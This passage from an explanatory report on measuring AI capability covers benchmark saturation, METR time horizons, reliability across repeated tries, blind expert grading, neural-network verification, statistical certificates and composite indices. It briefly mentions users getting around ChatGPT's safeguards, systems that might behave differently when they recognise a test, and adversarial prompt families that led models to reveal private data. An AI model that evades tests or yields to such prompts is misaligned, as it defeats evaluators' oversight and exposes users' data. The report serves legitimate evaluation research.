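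A simple model shows why a saturated test stops measuring depth. Suppose every question has difficulty h, a system has ability a on the same scale, and its chance of a correct answer is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − h))).

When a system's ability rises from one unit below h to one unit above, its expected score rises from 27% to 73%. The same rise in ability from four units above h to six raises the score only from 98.2% to 99.8%, which is less than one extra correct answer on a 50-question test. The test is equally uninformative far below h, where every system scores close to zero. A test with one level of difficulty therefore measures depth only within a band around that level, and GPT-6 Astra is now outside the band that Tier 4 covers.

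Humanity's Last Exam is a broader test, with 2,500 expert-level questions from dozens of subjects. Its makers tried each question on leading models and removed it if any answered correctly, according to Texas A&M University (2026). The first scores were therefore low partly by design. The paper that introduced the test (Phan et al., 2025) reported a best score of 8%. Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* reports that the record was 48.4% by February 2026 and that human experts score about 90% in their own fields. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports 74.2% for Fable 5.2 with tools.

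The room left for improvement may be smaller than these figures suggest, because some of the official answers are wrong. *Humanity's Last Exam*, an encyclopedia article on the test, reports that the research organisation FutureHouse estimated in 2025 that about 30% of the answers to the text-only chemistry and biology questions could be incorrect. The test's makers partially replicated the finding. If the estimate is right, a model that answered all those questions correctly would score only about 70% on them. Scores can therefore saturate well below 100%, and a model that scores above the answer key's accuracy must have matched some of its wrong answers.

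### Unsolved problems

Some problems have no known answer, but anyone can check an answer once someone proposes one. Factoring a very large number can take months of computation, while multiplying the proposed factors takes an instant. A counterexample to a conjecture is often just as easy to check, and a computer can check a proof written in a suitable formal language.

An ordinary exam contains only problems its writers could solve, which limits its difficulty. Nobody has solved open problems, so a model can't reach the top of the scale by matching the best people, and it can't have memorised the answers. Epoch AI now runs a separate benchmark of such problems, FrontierMath: Open Problems.

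AI systems already produce results at this level. Kelly and colleagues cite AI-assisted, formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid motion, and a formalisation of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers.

Solving an open problem is strong evidence of a high ceiling but doesn't measure it exactly. A problem may have stayed open for decades because it is very hard, or because few people tried the right approach. A failure is also hard to interpret, since the conjecture a model is trying to prove may be false. Each problem works as a test only once, because later models can learn the published solution. To estimate how often a system succeeds, evaluators would also have to record every problem it attempted, including the ones it failed to solve.

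### Task length

Another way to put tasks on a scale is to measure how long people take to do them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, uses this method for software tasks. Its 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a system has a 50% chance of completing. GPT-4 has a horizon of about four minutes. The horizon doesn't measure how long the system works, which may be much less.

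Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe how METR measures depth. The suite they analysed has 228 tasks, such as writing a function or training a classifier, in 79 families of related tasks. People and AI systems receive the same instructions, and the same program scores their answers. Software engineers typically make about four attempts at a task, and its human time is the geometric mean of the times taken in the successful attempts. If one engineer succeeds in one hour and another in four, the human time is √(1 × 4), or two hours.

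METR paid the engineers extra for speed or success, according to a review on the blog emptysqua.re. The engineers failed if they gave up, submitted a wrong answer or took more than eight hours. The AI systems had no time limit and a generous limit on how much text they could process.

Each AI system attempts the tasks several times. METR then fits a curve that relates its chance of success, p, to the human time, t:

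ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t.

The constants α and β describe one system. The left side is zero when p is 50%, so the 50% horizon is 2^(α/β). For p = 80% the left side is ln 4, or about 1.386, which gives

80% horizon = 50% horizon / 2^(1.386/β).

The gap between the two horizons therefore depends only on β, which sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of 14 hours 30 minutes and an 80% horizon of 1 hour 3 minutes, according to a copy of a Wikipedia article at wikwiand-revamp.pages.dev. These figures imply a β of about 0.37. The same curve gives rough horizons for higher success rates.

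| Chance of success | Human time of the task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 14 hours 30 minutes |
| 80% | 1 hour 3 minutes |
| 90% | about 14 minutes |
| 95% | about 3 minutes |

The last two rows extend the curve to high success rates, where small errors in its shape matter a lot. Even so, they show that a statement about depth depends heavily on the required reliability, since the same system could be described as able to do two days' work or three minutes' work.

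*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced the measure and found that the horizons of leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes at the time. METR released an update on 20 November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Doubling every seven months multiplies the horizon by about 3.3 in a year, while doubling every 3.6 months multiplies it by about 10.

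### Objections to time horizons

For 29% of the 228 tasks, METR had no valid measurement of how long humans take and used an expert's estimate instead. Estimates are more common for long tasks. When METR (2026) introduced this version of the suite in January, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the results with this uncertainty included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons were less certain. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. Accounting for failed human attempts, which the usual method leaves out, raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, because people who run out of time would have needed longer than those who succeeded.

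The trend is more robust than the horizons because some errors cancel out. If every human time is half its true value, every horizon is also halved, but the doubling time is unchanged. Errors that grow with task length don't cancel. For example, if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled engineers, the long tasks would look too short compared with the others. ErnestScribbler couldn't test for this without more data.

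Nguyen and Fithian question whether equal steps on the scale represent equal gains in ability. METR assumes in its curve that difficulty for an AI system rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated the shape of this relationship from the results of 26 AI systems. Difficulty hardly changed between 2 and 30 minutes of human time but rose almost steadily outside that range. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The 90% and 95% rows in the table for Claude Opus 4.6 fall in the 2-to-30-minute range, where human time is least informative about difficulty.

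To test their curve, Nguyen and Fithian fitted it to some families of tasks and predicted results on the others. It did better than METR's approach on all 12 of their measures, with most of the improvement for systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. The general trend still holds after the correction. When they estimated each system's ability directly, without converting it into human time, the estimates rose almost exactly as METR's horizons did.

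The time people take on a task may also be a poor guide to its difficulty outside software. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's own work on video understanding, which found little relation between how long people took and how often AI systems succeeded. They also cite a study by Mertens and colleagues that found human time a weak predictor across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. A time horizon for work in general would therefore be hard to interpret.

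The software tasks also have answers that a program can score. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), includes new tasks that require judgment. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. A week-long time horizon on software tasks therefore doesn't mean that a model can do every job that takes a person a week.

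Time horizons saturate too. In January, METR noted that its suite had relatively few tasks that the latest models couldn't complete. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, slightly below the Wikipedia figure, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the number literally. The model failed too few long tasks to determine where its success rate falls to 50%.

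METR responded in November by adding tasks that it estimates would take people far longer. Measuring their length takes a lot of skilled work, because four attempts at a 40-hour task take up to 160 hours and the suite needs many such tasks. Nguyen and Fithian also warn that the relation between human time and difficulty may change again for longer tasks. A doubling from one week to two could be a larger or smaller gain in ability than a doubling from one hour to two.

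### Repeated success

An AI system with a 50% horizon of five hours is likely to complete some five-hour tasks nearly every time and others almost never, rather than having an even chance on each. Nguyen and Fithian examined repeated attempts by the same system at the same task. If the attempts were independent, with the success rates that METR's type of curve predicts, about 60% of these groups of attempts should have been all successes or all failures, but 83% were.

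If each try succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k tries (pass@k) is 1 − (1 − p)^k, and the chance that all k tries succeed (pass^k) is p^k. The gap between them widens quickly as k grows. The figures for ten tries are as follows.

| Success rate per try | At least one success in ten | Ten successes in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 97.2% | 0.0006% |
| 50% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
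| 80% | over 99.99% | 10.7% |
| 95% | over 99.99% | 59.9% |
| 99% | over 99.99% | 90.4% |

A system that succeeds 95% of the time has only about a 60% chance of ten successes in a row. It would need to succeed about 99.5% of the time to have a 95% chance.

Repeated attempts at a task often aren't independent. Suppose a system always succeeds on 95 out of 100 tasks and always fails on the other five. If someone picks a task at random and runs it ten times, the chance of ten successes is 95%, the same as the system's average success rate. But if a job has ten different steps, each drawn at random from a large collection of such tasks, the chance of completing it is about 60%, as it would be if attempts were independent. Consistency on each task therefore helps a user who repeats one task much more than a user who needs a long chain of different ones.

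*Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) notes that a model with 96% to 98% accuracy can still fail most multi-step tasks. If errors are independent and every step has to succeed, a model with 96% accuracy per step is more likely to fail than succeed once a task has 17 steps, and a model with 98% accuracy once it has 35.

Humanity's First Exam, the test of simple prompts described earlier, measures repeated success directly. Google DeepMind released it on 24 November 2026 (Kelly, 2026, *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*). Kelly and colleagues identified separate skills from widely shared social media posts about AI systems failing at elementary tasks, then wrote new prompts for each skill. Each prompt had to be easy to explain and solvable without special knowledge, and a failure on it had to look absurd for a leading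 model. In one, the system must name the colour of the third letter of each word on a neon sign.

The five best models scored between 80.5% and 92.4% on the strict measure, which gives credit for a family of four prompts only if all sixteen answers are right. GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest, according to Faisal (2026) in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*.

Kelly and colleagues compared 12 representative models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. All of them scored at least 98.5% when one success per family was enough, but weaker models did far worse when they had to succeed every time, and the lowest score was 18.6%. A test that gave full credit for a single success would have shown almost no difference between the 12 models.

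Six runs per prompt are enough to reveal frequent failures but not rare ones. By the formula for perfect scores given earlier, six correct answers out of six on a prompt are compatible with a failure rate of up to 39%. Evidence of a model's overall reliability comes from combining many prompts. Rojas reports that the confidence intervals treat each family as a unit, and that DeepMind keeps 432 of the prompts private.

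### Expert grading

Much professional work has no single correct answer, but evaluators can still judge whether a system's work is as good as an expert's. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes a test of six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's staff. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two models on Epoch's overall index of benchmark results.

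Graders may be biased for or against work they know comes from an AI system, so blind grading removes names and other clues to who did the work. Experts and the system receive the same assignment, and other experts compare the results in pairs, choosing the better one or calling a tie. The system's score is its share of wins, with each tie counting as half a win. If it wins 40 of 100 comparisons, ties 20 and loses 40, it scores 50%, meaning graders consider its work about as good as the experts'.

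This score measures depth relative to the experts used for comparison. The same system might beat recent graduates in 70% of comparisons and specialists in only 30%, so the result means little without a description of the experts and how much time they had. Blinding can fail if graders recognise an AI system's style. Graders may also prefer work that is longer or better presented, even when its content is worse.

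A harder problem arises when a system knows more than its graders. Suppose a share e of the system's answers contain a serious error. Graders notice a share d of these errors, and they wrongly reject a share f of the correct answers. They then reject

e·d + (1 − e)·f

of the answers in total. For two systems with error rates e₁ and e₂, the difference in rejection rates is

(e₁ − e₂)(d − f).

Suppose two systems have error rates of 30% and 10%. If graders notice 80% of errors and wrongly reject 10% of correct answers, they will measure the 20-point difference as 14 points. If the errors become so subtle that graders notice only 20% of them, the measured difference shrinks to 2 points. When graders reject correct and incorrect answers equally often, the two systems look the same however much they differ. Adding more graders of the same kind makes the estimate more precise, but the measured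 difference remains too small.

Chess avoids this problem because the rules decide who has won, so people can tell which of two programs is stronger even if they don't understand their moves. A research plan or a legal strategy may take years to succeed or fail, and the outcome also depends on luck. Until then, evaluators can give graders more time and better tools, or divide the work into parts that they can check separately. These steps raise d, but a reliable comparison still requires someone or something that can recognise the errors.

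### High ceilings and low floors

The same kind of AI system can help prove a famous theorem and miscount coffee mugs. Kelly and colleagues call this the "jagged frontier", a term other researchers had already used for the uneven boundary between what AI systems can and can't do. Part of the explanation is that a system can succeed on a hard problem by making many attempts. A system with a 1% chance of solving a problem has a 99.3% chance of solving it at least once in 500 independent attempts, and a reliable checker can then pick out the solution. A user who asks a simple question once and can't check the answer has to rely on a single attempt.

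Training also raises the best performance a model can reach more in some areas than in others. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers, has brought large gains in mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers. According to Newsroom America, the method is harder to use where success is poorly defined or takes a long time to confirm.

Tasks that people find easy can also require skills that hard problems don't. A proof in number theory, for example, doesn't require a model to locate objects in a picture. In Humanity's First Exam, mistakes about position, direction or path in an image made up 31% of the wrong answers, and miscounted objects another 23%. Letting models reason for longer helped much less with visual perception than with text and symbols, so extra computation that lets a model solve harder mathematics problems can barely improve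 its performance on easy visual tasks.

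## Can anything be proved about a general-purpose model?

The proofs for games require that a program can work through every position that matters and that the rules determine which result is correct. Neither condition holds for a general-purpose model.

A language model's possible inputs are finite, but there are too many to enumerate in practice. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^500 different prompts of 100 tokens, compared with about 2 × 10^170 legal positions in full-sized Go. The proof for checkers could skip most positions because a player needs only one good move at each turn. A proof about a language model can't skip prompts in this way, because a user may type any of them.

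The other problem is that an evaluator can't prove an answer is correct without first stating exactly what "correct" means. Unlimited computing power wouldn't solve this, because no formal rule defines a fair summary or a sound legal memo the way the rules of chess define checkmate.

Evaluators can still prove narrower claims, of four main kinds.

| Guarantee | What the evaluator specifies | What the result establishes | Inputs covered |
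|---|---|---|---|
| Neural-network verification | a condition on the network's output | the condition holds without exception | every input in a stated region |
| Statistical certificate | a program that generates prompts, and a way to grade answers | the success rate lies in a certain range, with a stated confidence | prompts from that program |
| Proof from internal workings | a task, and an account of how the network does it | a minimum accuracy | every input, for very small networks |
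| Checked output | a formal statement of the problem | one answer is correct | one problem |

### Neural-network verification

A verification tool takes a network and a region of inputs, such as all images that differ slightly from a given photograph, and tries to prove that the output meets a condition throughout the region. As with the certified region of a game, the guarantee applies only inside this region. The region contains too many inputs to test one by one, so the tool calculates with ranges instead of single numbers, a method called bound propagation.

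Consider a network with one input x, between −1 and 1, and two neurons:

a = max(0, x) and b = max(0, −x).

The output is y = a + b, and the evaluator wants to prove that y never exceeds 1.5. The simplest method finds the range of each neuron separately. Both a and b lie between 0 and 1, so y lies between 0 and 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the claim. The method doesn't account for a being positive only when x is positive, and b only when x is negative, which means they can't both be 1. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021), a textbook, warns that such techniques "can make stupid mistakes due to severe overapproximations".

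One remedy is to split the region. When x is between 0 and 1, b is 0 and a is at most 1, so y is at most 1. In the other half, a is 0 and b is at most 1, so y is again at most 1. The claim is therefore true for the whole region.

Another remedy is to bound each neuron with a straight line instead of a number. Between −1 and 1, max(0, x) is never above the line (x + 1)/2, and max(0, −x) is never above (1 − x)/2. Adding the two gives

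y ≤ (x + 1)/2 + (1 − x)/2 = 1.

The x cancels, and the claim follows without any splitting. The best current tools combine both remedies, carrying linear bounds through the network layer by layer and splitting the problem wherever the bounds are too loose. If a correct tool completes a proof, the condition holds for every input in the region, but a tool may run out of time and leave the question open.

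An early target for proof was ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has 300 neurons, takes five numbers describing the situation and scores five possible advisories. A property to be proved might be that the network never advises staying on course when another aircraft is close and straight ahead. Researchers published ten properties for these networks in 2017. Evaluators check four of them on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each, which makes 186 cases. The original checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished.

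Verification tools have since improved. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three tools settled all 186 cases, with a limit of 116 seconds per case. They proved the property in 139 cases and found a counterexample in the other 47, so about a quarter of the claims were false even for networks with five inputs.

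The networks in the competition had between about 100 and 138 million parameters, the numbers that a network learns in training. The table shows some results for the winning tool, α,β-CROWN.

| Networks | Parameters | Cases | Proved | Refuted | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
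| VGGNet16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

Size alone doesn't determine how hard a network is to verify. The vision transformers, which belong to the same family of designs as language models, are about 2,000 times smaller than VGGNet16. Their makers had cut them down to two or three layers, yet many of their cases remained unsettled, partly because the makers had left out cases that a simple method could prove.

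For the image classifiers, the property is local robustness, meaning that no sufficiently small change to a particular image changes the network's answer. A proof about one photograph of a dog doesn't cover another photograph of the same dog. To describe performance on a whole domain, evaluators verify the network around many test images and count the successes. One classifier that Ladner and colleagues describe labels 83.5% of 10,000 test images correctly. With up to 1,000 seconds per image, α,β-CROWN proved that the classifier was both correct and robust to changes of up to 2 brightness steps out of 255 on 66.0% of the images. Each proof is exact, but the 66.0% is an average over a test sample, so applying it to new images requires the same assumptions as a benchmark score.

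Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one incorrect answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. α,β-CROWN did so once. ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision transformer cases, far more than any other tool, but it gave ten wrong answers elsewhere in the competition, and the transformer test contains few cases with known counterexamples that could expose a false proof. The organisers hope that tools will eventually have to output proofs that a separate program can check.

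### Statistical certificates for language models

*Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) argues that these methods can't work for modern language models. The bounds become too loose as networks grow, and the tools need access to parameters that companies keep private. More basically, attackers keep finding prompts that make a model misbehave, so a claim that it never fails would usually be false. The paper therefore tries to prove how often a model succeeds instead.

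*QuaCer-C* (Chaudhary, Jain and Singh, 2024) applied this idea to questions about facts. It starts from a knowledge graph, a network of linked facts that might connect a film to its director and the director to a birthplace. A program picks a random set of connected facts and turns them into a prompt, such as a question about where the film's director was born. In a later version, *Certifying Reading Comprehension in Large Language Models*, the program also adds distracting text and replaces words with synonyms.

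The evaluator draws N prompts independently from this program and counts the k correct answers. The Clopper–Pearson method then gives a range for the true success rate p. For a 95% interval, the lower end is the value of p at which k or more successes would have a probability of only 2.5%:

Σ C(N, i) p^i (1 − p)^(N−i) = 0.025, summing from i = k to N.

The upper end is the value at which k or fewer successes would have that probability. If a model answers 270 of 300 prompts correctly, the interval runs from about 86.0% to 93.2%. The zero-failure bound is a one-sided version of the same calculation.

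Mathematically, a certificate is a confidence interval for a test score. It has a firmer basis than most benchmark intervals because the program defines the full collection of prompts and samples from it at random, whereas most benchmark makers collect their items in other ways. A certificate is still weaker than a solved endgame, because about one 95% interval in twenty can miss the true rate, and even a correct interval doesn't show which prompts will fail.

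The first certificates covered models from the Llama, Vicuna and Mistral families. *Quantitative Certification of Knowledge Comprehension in LLMs* (Chaudhary, Jain and Singh, 2024) reported that, among these, models with more parameters handled the questions better and Mistral did worst.

Later certificates deal with safety and privacy. *Lumos* introduces a programming language for defining families of prompts, including ones with images. Chaudhary and colleagues found that Qwen-VL, a model that takes images and text, had at most a 10% chance of responding safely to driving scenes with a right turn in the rain. They also found, with 95% confidence, that a small Qwen-3 model had at least a 24% chance of revealing private email information when given prompts from an adversarial family.

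*BEAVER* (2025) computes a bound that covers everything a model could generate in response to a prompt, whereas an ordinary test observes only one answer. It pairs each request with one of 100 to 200 hostile sets of instructions and draws 300 of these prompts per task. For each of five models, at least 42% of the prompts in the privacy test were risky, with 95% confidence. Prompts that BEAVER couldn't classify as risky or safe count as safe, so the true share may be higher.

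These results apply only to the family of prompts that the program generates. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) shows how badly a limit can fail on other questions. It studies systems that answer a question when the model reports enough confidence and otherwise pass it to someone else. The evaluator sets the confidence threshold so that at most 20% of the answers are wrong. On ARC, a set of school science questions, the procedure certified a threshold at which a mid-sized Qwen model answered 99.8% of the questions and got 8.1% of those wrong.

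The study then applied thresholds set on ARC to TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. All five models exceeded the 20% limit. The smallest excess was 1.3 percentage points, for the same Qwen model, and the largest was 30.6, which means about half of the answers were wrong. Both tests consist of short English questions, yet the change of topic was enough to push the error rates over the limit.

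### Proofs based on a network's internal workings

Statistical certificates don't take into account how a model works internally. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study a network's parameters to try to work out the procedure it has learned. If they know that procedure, they may be able to prove something about all inputs without running the network on each one.

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried this on 151 tiny transformers. Each reads four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and has to output the largest. There are only 64^4 (about 16.8 million) possible inputs, so all of them can be run. This gives the exact accuracy, which averages 99.92%, and shorter proofs can be judged against it.

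The networks use a simple procedure. A transformer combines information from different tokens by giving each a weight, called attention. In these networks, raising a number by 1 multiplies its weight by about 3.4, so the largest number usually dominates, almost regardless of the order of the numbers, and the network copies it to the output.

One proof uses this account to limit the cases it checks to sequences with at most three different values: the largest number, the last number and one other. It assumes the worst-case order for these values. Shorter proofs use more of the account and check even less.

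| Proof | Approximate number of operations | Accuracy proved, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check sequences with at most three values | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use more of the account | 2 million | 70.2% |

The second proof needs about four million times fewer operations than the first, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. The third is even shorter, but it guarantees only 70.2% accuracy for networks that are almost always right. Some equally short proofs guaranteed only 0.0003%.

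The guarantees become weak because no account explains everything in a network. The unexplained parts have small effects that mostly cancel out in practice, but a proof has to cover the worst case, in which they all add up. If ten unexplained parts each shift a score by 0.1 in a random direction, the total shift is typically about 0.3, but the proof has to allow for a shift of 1. Gross and colleagues identify this build-up as a central obstacle to using the method on larger models, which have many more parts.

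*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes how researchers can also use such proofs to grade the explanations themselves. A faithful explanation should lead to a short proof with a tight bound, so a loose bound suggests that the researchers have missed something. This works even when the guarantee is too weak to rely on.

Later work deals with larger networks but makes more limited claims. *BlockCert* (2025) studies TinyLlama, a language model with 1.1 billion parameters, by replacing its layers with simplified versions. If the simplified version of layer i is off by at most ε_i, and no layer magnifies differences in its input, the total error is at most

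ε_1 + ε_2 + … + ε_n.

A computer has checked the proof of the general theorem behind this bound, but the theorem's premises rest on empirical evidence. BlockCert measures most of the errors on a sample of inputs, and it can't prove for all inputs how much each layer magnifies differences. It therefore doesn't claim a formal guarantee for every input.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) takes findings about how a network processes one input and proves that they hold, but only for a bounded set of similar inputs, such as five paraphrases of a sentence. Its methods target models the size of BERT-tiny and GPT-2, which are far smaller than today's leading models. The proofs concern the network's internal processing and don't establish that its answers are correct.

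### Outputs that a computer can check

For some tasks, evaluators can check the model's answer instead of proving anything about the model. Lean is a programming language in which people and AI systems write mathematical proofs. Whoever writes the proof first states the theorem in formal notation, and a small program called the kernel then checks that every step follows from the axioms or from earlier results. The check is the same whether a mathematician or a language model wrote the proof, and even if the proof was a guess.

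The AI-assisted progress on the Navier–Stokes problem that Kelly and colleagues cited in 2026 was formally verified in this general way, so readers can trust the result without trusting the AI system or understanding how it found the argument. They do have to check that the formal statement expresses the intended claim. In Lean, for instance, subtracting 3 from 2 within the natural numbers gives 0, so a carelessly written theorem can be true for the wrong reason.

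Counterexamples in the verification competition are also easy to check. The organisers ran each network on the submitted input and looked at the output. This worked equally well for the second-placed tool, Vibecheck, which researchers had built with an AI programming assistant. But running the network once can't confirm Vibecheck's claims that no counterexample exists.

A verified answer doesn't show how well the system will do on the next problem. One system might prove half of the theorems it attempts and another might prove one in a thousand, but a single verified proof from each would look equally good. Only a record of all their attempts would distinguish the two systems.

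Attaching the checker to the model does provide a guarantee for every problem that someone can state formally. If the combined system releases only proofs that the kernel accepts, it will never release an invalid one, assuming the kernel works correctly. The system may release nothing at all, so the guarantee does not cover how many problems the system can solve.

### Guaranteed safe AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose extending this approach from mathematical proofs to actions in the world. A guaranteed safe system, as they define it, has three components besides the AI. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. Assuming the world model is right, a verifier then proves that the system meets the specification or puts a bound on the probability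 of harm.

They argue for this by pointing to the limits of testing. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before releasing it, but users got around its safeguards within a day. Testers can miss a failure, and a system might behave differently if it can recognise a test. Even good results may not hold if conditions change. Dalrymple and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that completes a million miles without needing help. By the zero-failure bound, this supports a failure rate of at most about three per million miles, with 95% confidence. But other drivers may become more aggressive around such cars as they get used to them, and the figure would then no longer apply.

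The proposal's main weakness is that the world model and the specification may be the hardest parts. In chess, the rules serve as both, and they are exact. For a system that acts among people, someone would have to define harm and describe how any action might cause it. If the definition or the description leaves something out, the verifier can produce a valid proof that a dangerous system meets its specification.

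Dalrymple and colleagues accept that harm and causation are hard to formalise, but reply that theoretical definitions exist and that developers can sometimes define harm for a particular setting instead of in general. Where one specification seems inadequate, developers could require a system to satisfy several, or a range of specifications learned from data. The world model only has to cover the effects that matter to the specification, and where it is uncertain it can overstate the danger. They also point out that testing relies on strong assumptions too, mainly that future inputs will resemble the tested ones.

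The reply is convincing for narrow systems, and the verification competition already includes small examples. In one, the AI is a network that controls a drone, and the specification requires the drone to return to a stable state from anywhere in a given region. The verifier α,β-CROWN settled all 80 cases, proving 68 and refuting 12. The world model is another small network trained to approximate how a drone moves in two dimensions. The proofs therefore apply to the approximation, and engineers would have to measure separately how closely it matches a real drone.

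They could do that by flying one. For a general-purpose assistant that writes messages and runs code, the world model would have to include how people and other software respond, and there is no comparable way to measure its error across everything the assistant might do. Dalrymple and colleagues expect powerful AI to create situations without precedent, and they give this as a reason to distrust test results. A world model written before such situations arose would also omit them, unless its developers had allowed for them.

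## How is breadth turned into a number or a profile?

Evaluators summarise breadth either with one number for a whole system or with a profile, which is a set of separate estimates for different abilities. The simplest number is the average score over all the test items, but it depends on the mixture of items as well as on the system. Burnell, Burden and colleagues, in *Not a Number*, give the example of an agent that has to find its way to a reward and succeeds in 50 of 100 trials. The evaluator then adds 1,000 trials in which the reward is directly in front of the agent. If it succeeds in all of them, its success rate rises to

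(50 + 1,000) / 1,100 ≈ 95%,

although it navigates no better than before.

Systems with the same average score can also differ in important ways. Burnell and colleagues imagine two self-driving cars that complete the same share of their trips. One drives almost perfectly in good visibility but struggles on winding roads in fog. The other copes with any weather but occasionally crashes, seemingly at random. An operator can make the first car much safer by keeping it off the road in fog, but has no similar way to protect the second.

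Burnell and colleagues suggest sorting the trials by features that make them harder, such as the size of the reward and its distance from the agent. The evaluator calculates the success rate for each combination of features and averages the rates. The 1,000 easy trials would all fall into one combination, so together they would count only once. How much each kind of trial counts still depends on which features the evaluator chooses and how finely they divide them.

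### Weighted composites

A composite index sets the weights openly. If a system scores s_i on test i, the index is

I = w_1 s_1 + w_2 s_2 + … + w_n s_n,

where the weights w_i add up to 1. A well-known example is the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* describes version 5.0, which dates from October 2026. It has nine tests in four categories, and each category counts for 25%.

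| Category | Test | What the model has to do | Items | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase | complete office tasks and produce files | 91 | 15% |
| Knowledge work | AutomationBench-AA | automate work in business software | 657 | 5% |
| Knowledge work | GDP.pdf | answer questions about long documents | 100 | 5% |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | change the code of open-source projects | 132 | 15% |
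| Coding | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | carry out tasks with typed commands | 66 | 10% |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science | carry out scientific tasks with typed commands | 70 | 15% |
| Science | CritPt v2, hard subset | give answers as formulas, numbers or code | 40 | 10% |
| General | AA-Omniscience | answer questions without inventing facts | 3,000 | 15% |
| General | HLE-Diamond | answer questions of knowledge and reasoning | 1,000 | 10% |

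The weights give some items far more influence than others. One CritPt item is worth 0.25 points of the index (10%/40). AA-Omniscience counts for 15%, with 10% for accuracy and 5% for avoiding invented answers, so one of its items adds only about 0.003 points for accuracy. The index's breadth is also limited. It consists mainly of English text, and tests in which the model uses tools make up 70% of the weight. Artificial Analysis measures image input, speech and other languages separately.

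The content and weights of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index change often. Version 4.0 replaced tests that the leading models had mastered, which brought the top scores down to 50 or below, according to VentureBeat's *Artificial Analysis overhauls its AI Intelligence Index*. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) upgraded three tests, removed one and shifted weight towards agent tasks. In August, Artificial Analysis (2026) changed the model that grades some answers. Most scores moved by less than a point, but Muse Spark 1.2's rose by 2.7. A model's score can therefore change even when the model hasn't. Raschka (2026) records the scores for versions 4.3.2 and 5.0 separately in *AA Intelligence Index*.

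Any weighted average lets strength in one domain make up for weakness in another, at a rate set by the weights. System A from the earlier example scores 100% in chess endgames and 20% in each of three other domains, while system B scores 40% in all four. If chess endgames have weight w, A's index is 20 + 80w and B's is always 40. The two are equal when w is 25%, and A, the narrower system, scores higher at any greater weight.

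### The AGI score

*A Definition of AGI* proposes a composite score that limits how much strength in one area can make up for weakness in another. It divides the abilities of a well-educated adult into ten areas, each worth at most 10%, and a total of 100% means AGI. A system that proves new theorems gets no more credit for mathematics than one that has mastered the listed skills, which run from arithmetic to calculus. The score therefore measures how much of the range a system covers at a fixed depth.

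The ten abilities come from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities. Psychologists built it mainly with factor analysis, a statistical method for finding a few underlying abilities that could explain why people who do well on one test tend to do well on certain others. The paper gives scores for two OpenAI models.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
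| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 5% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
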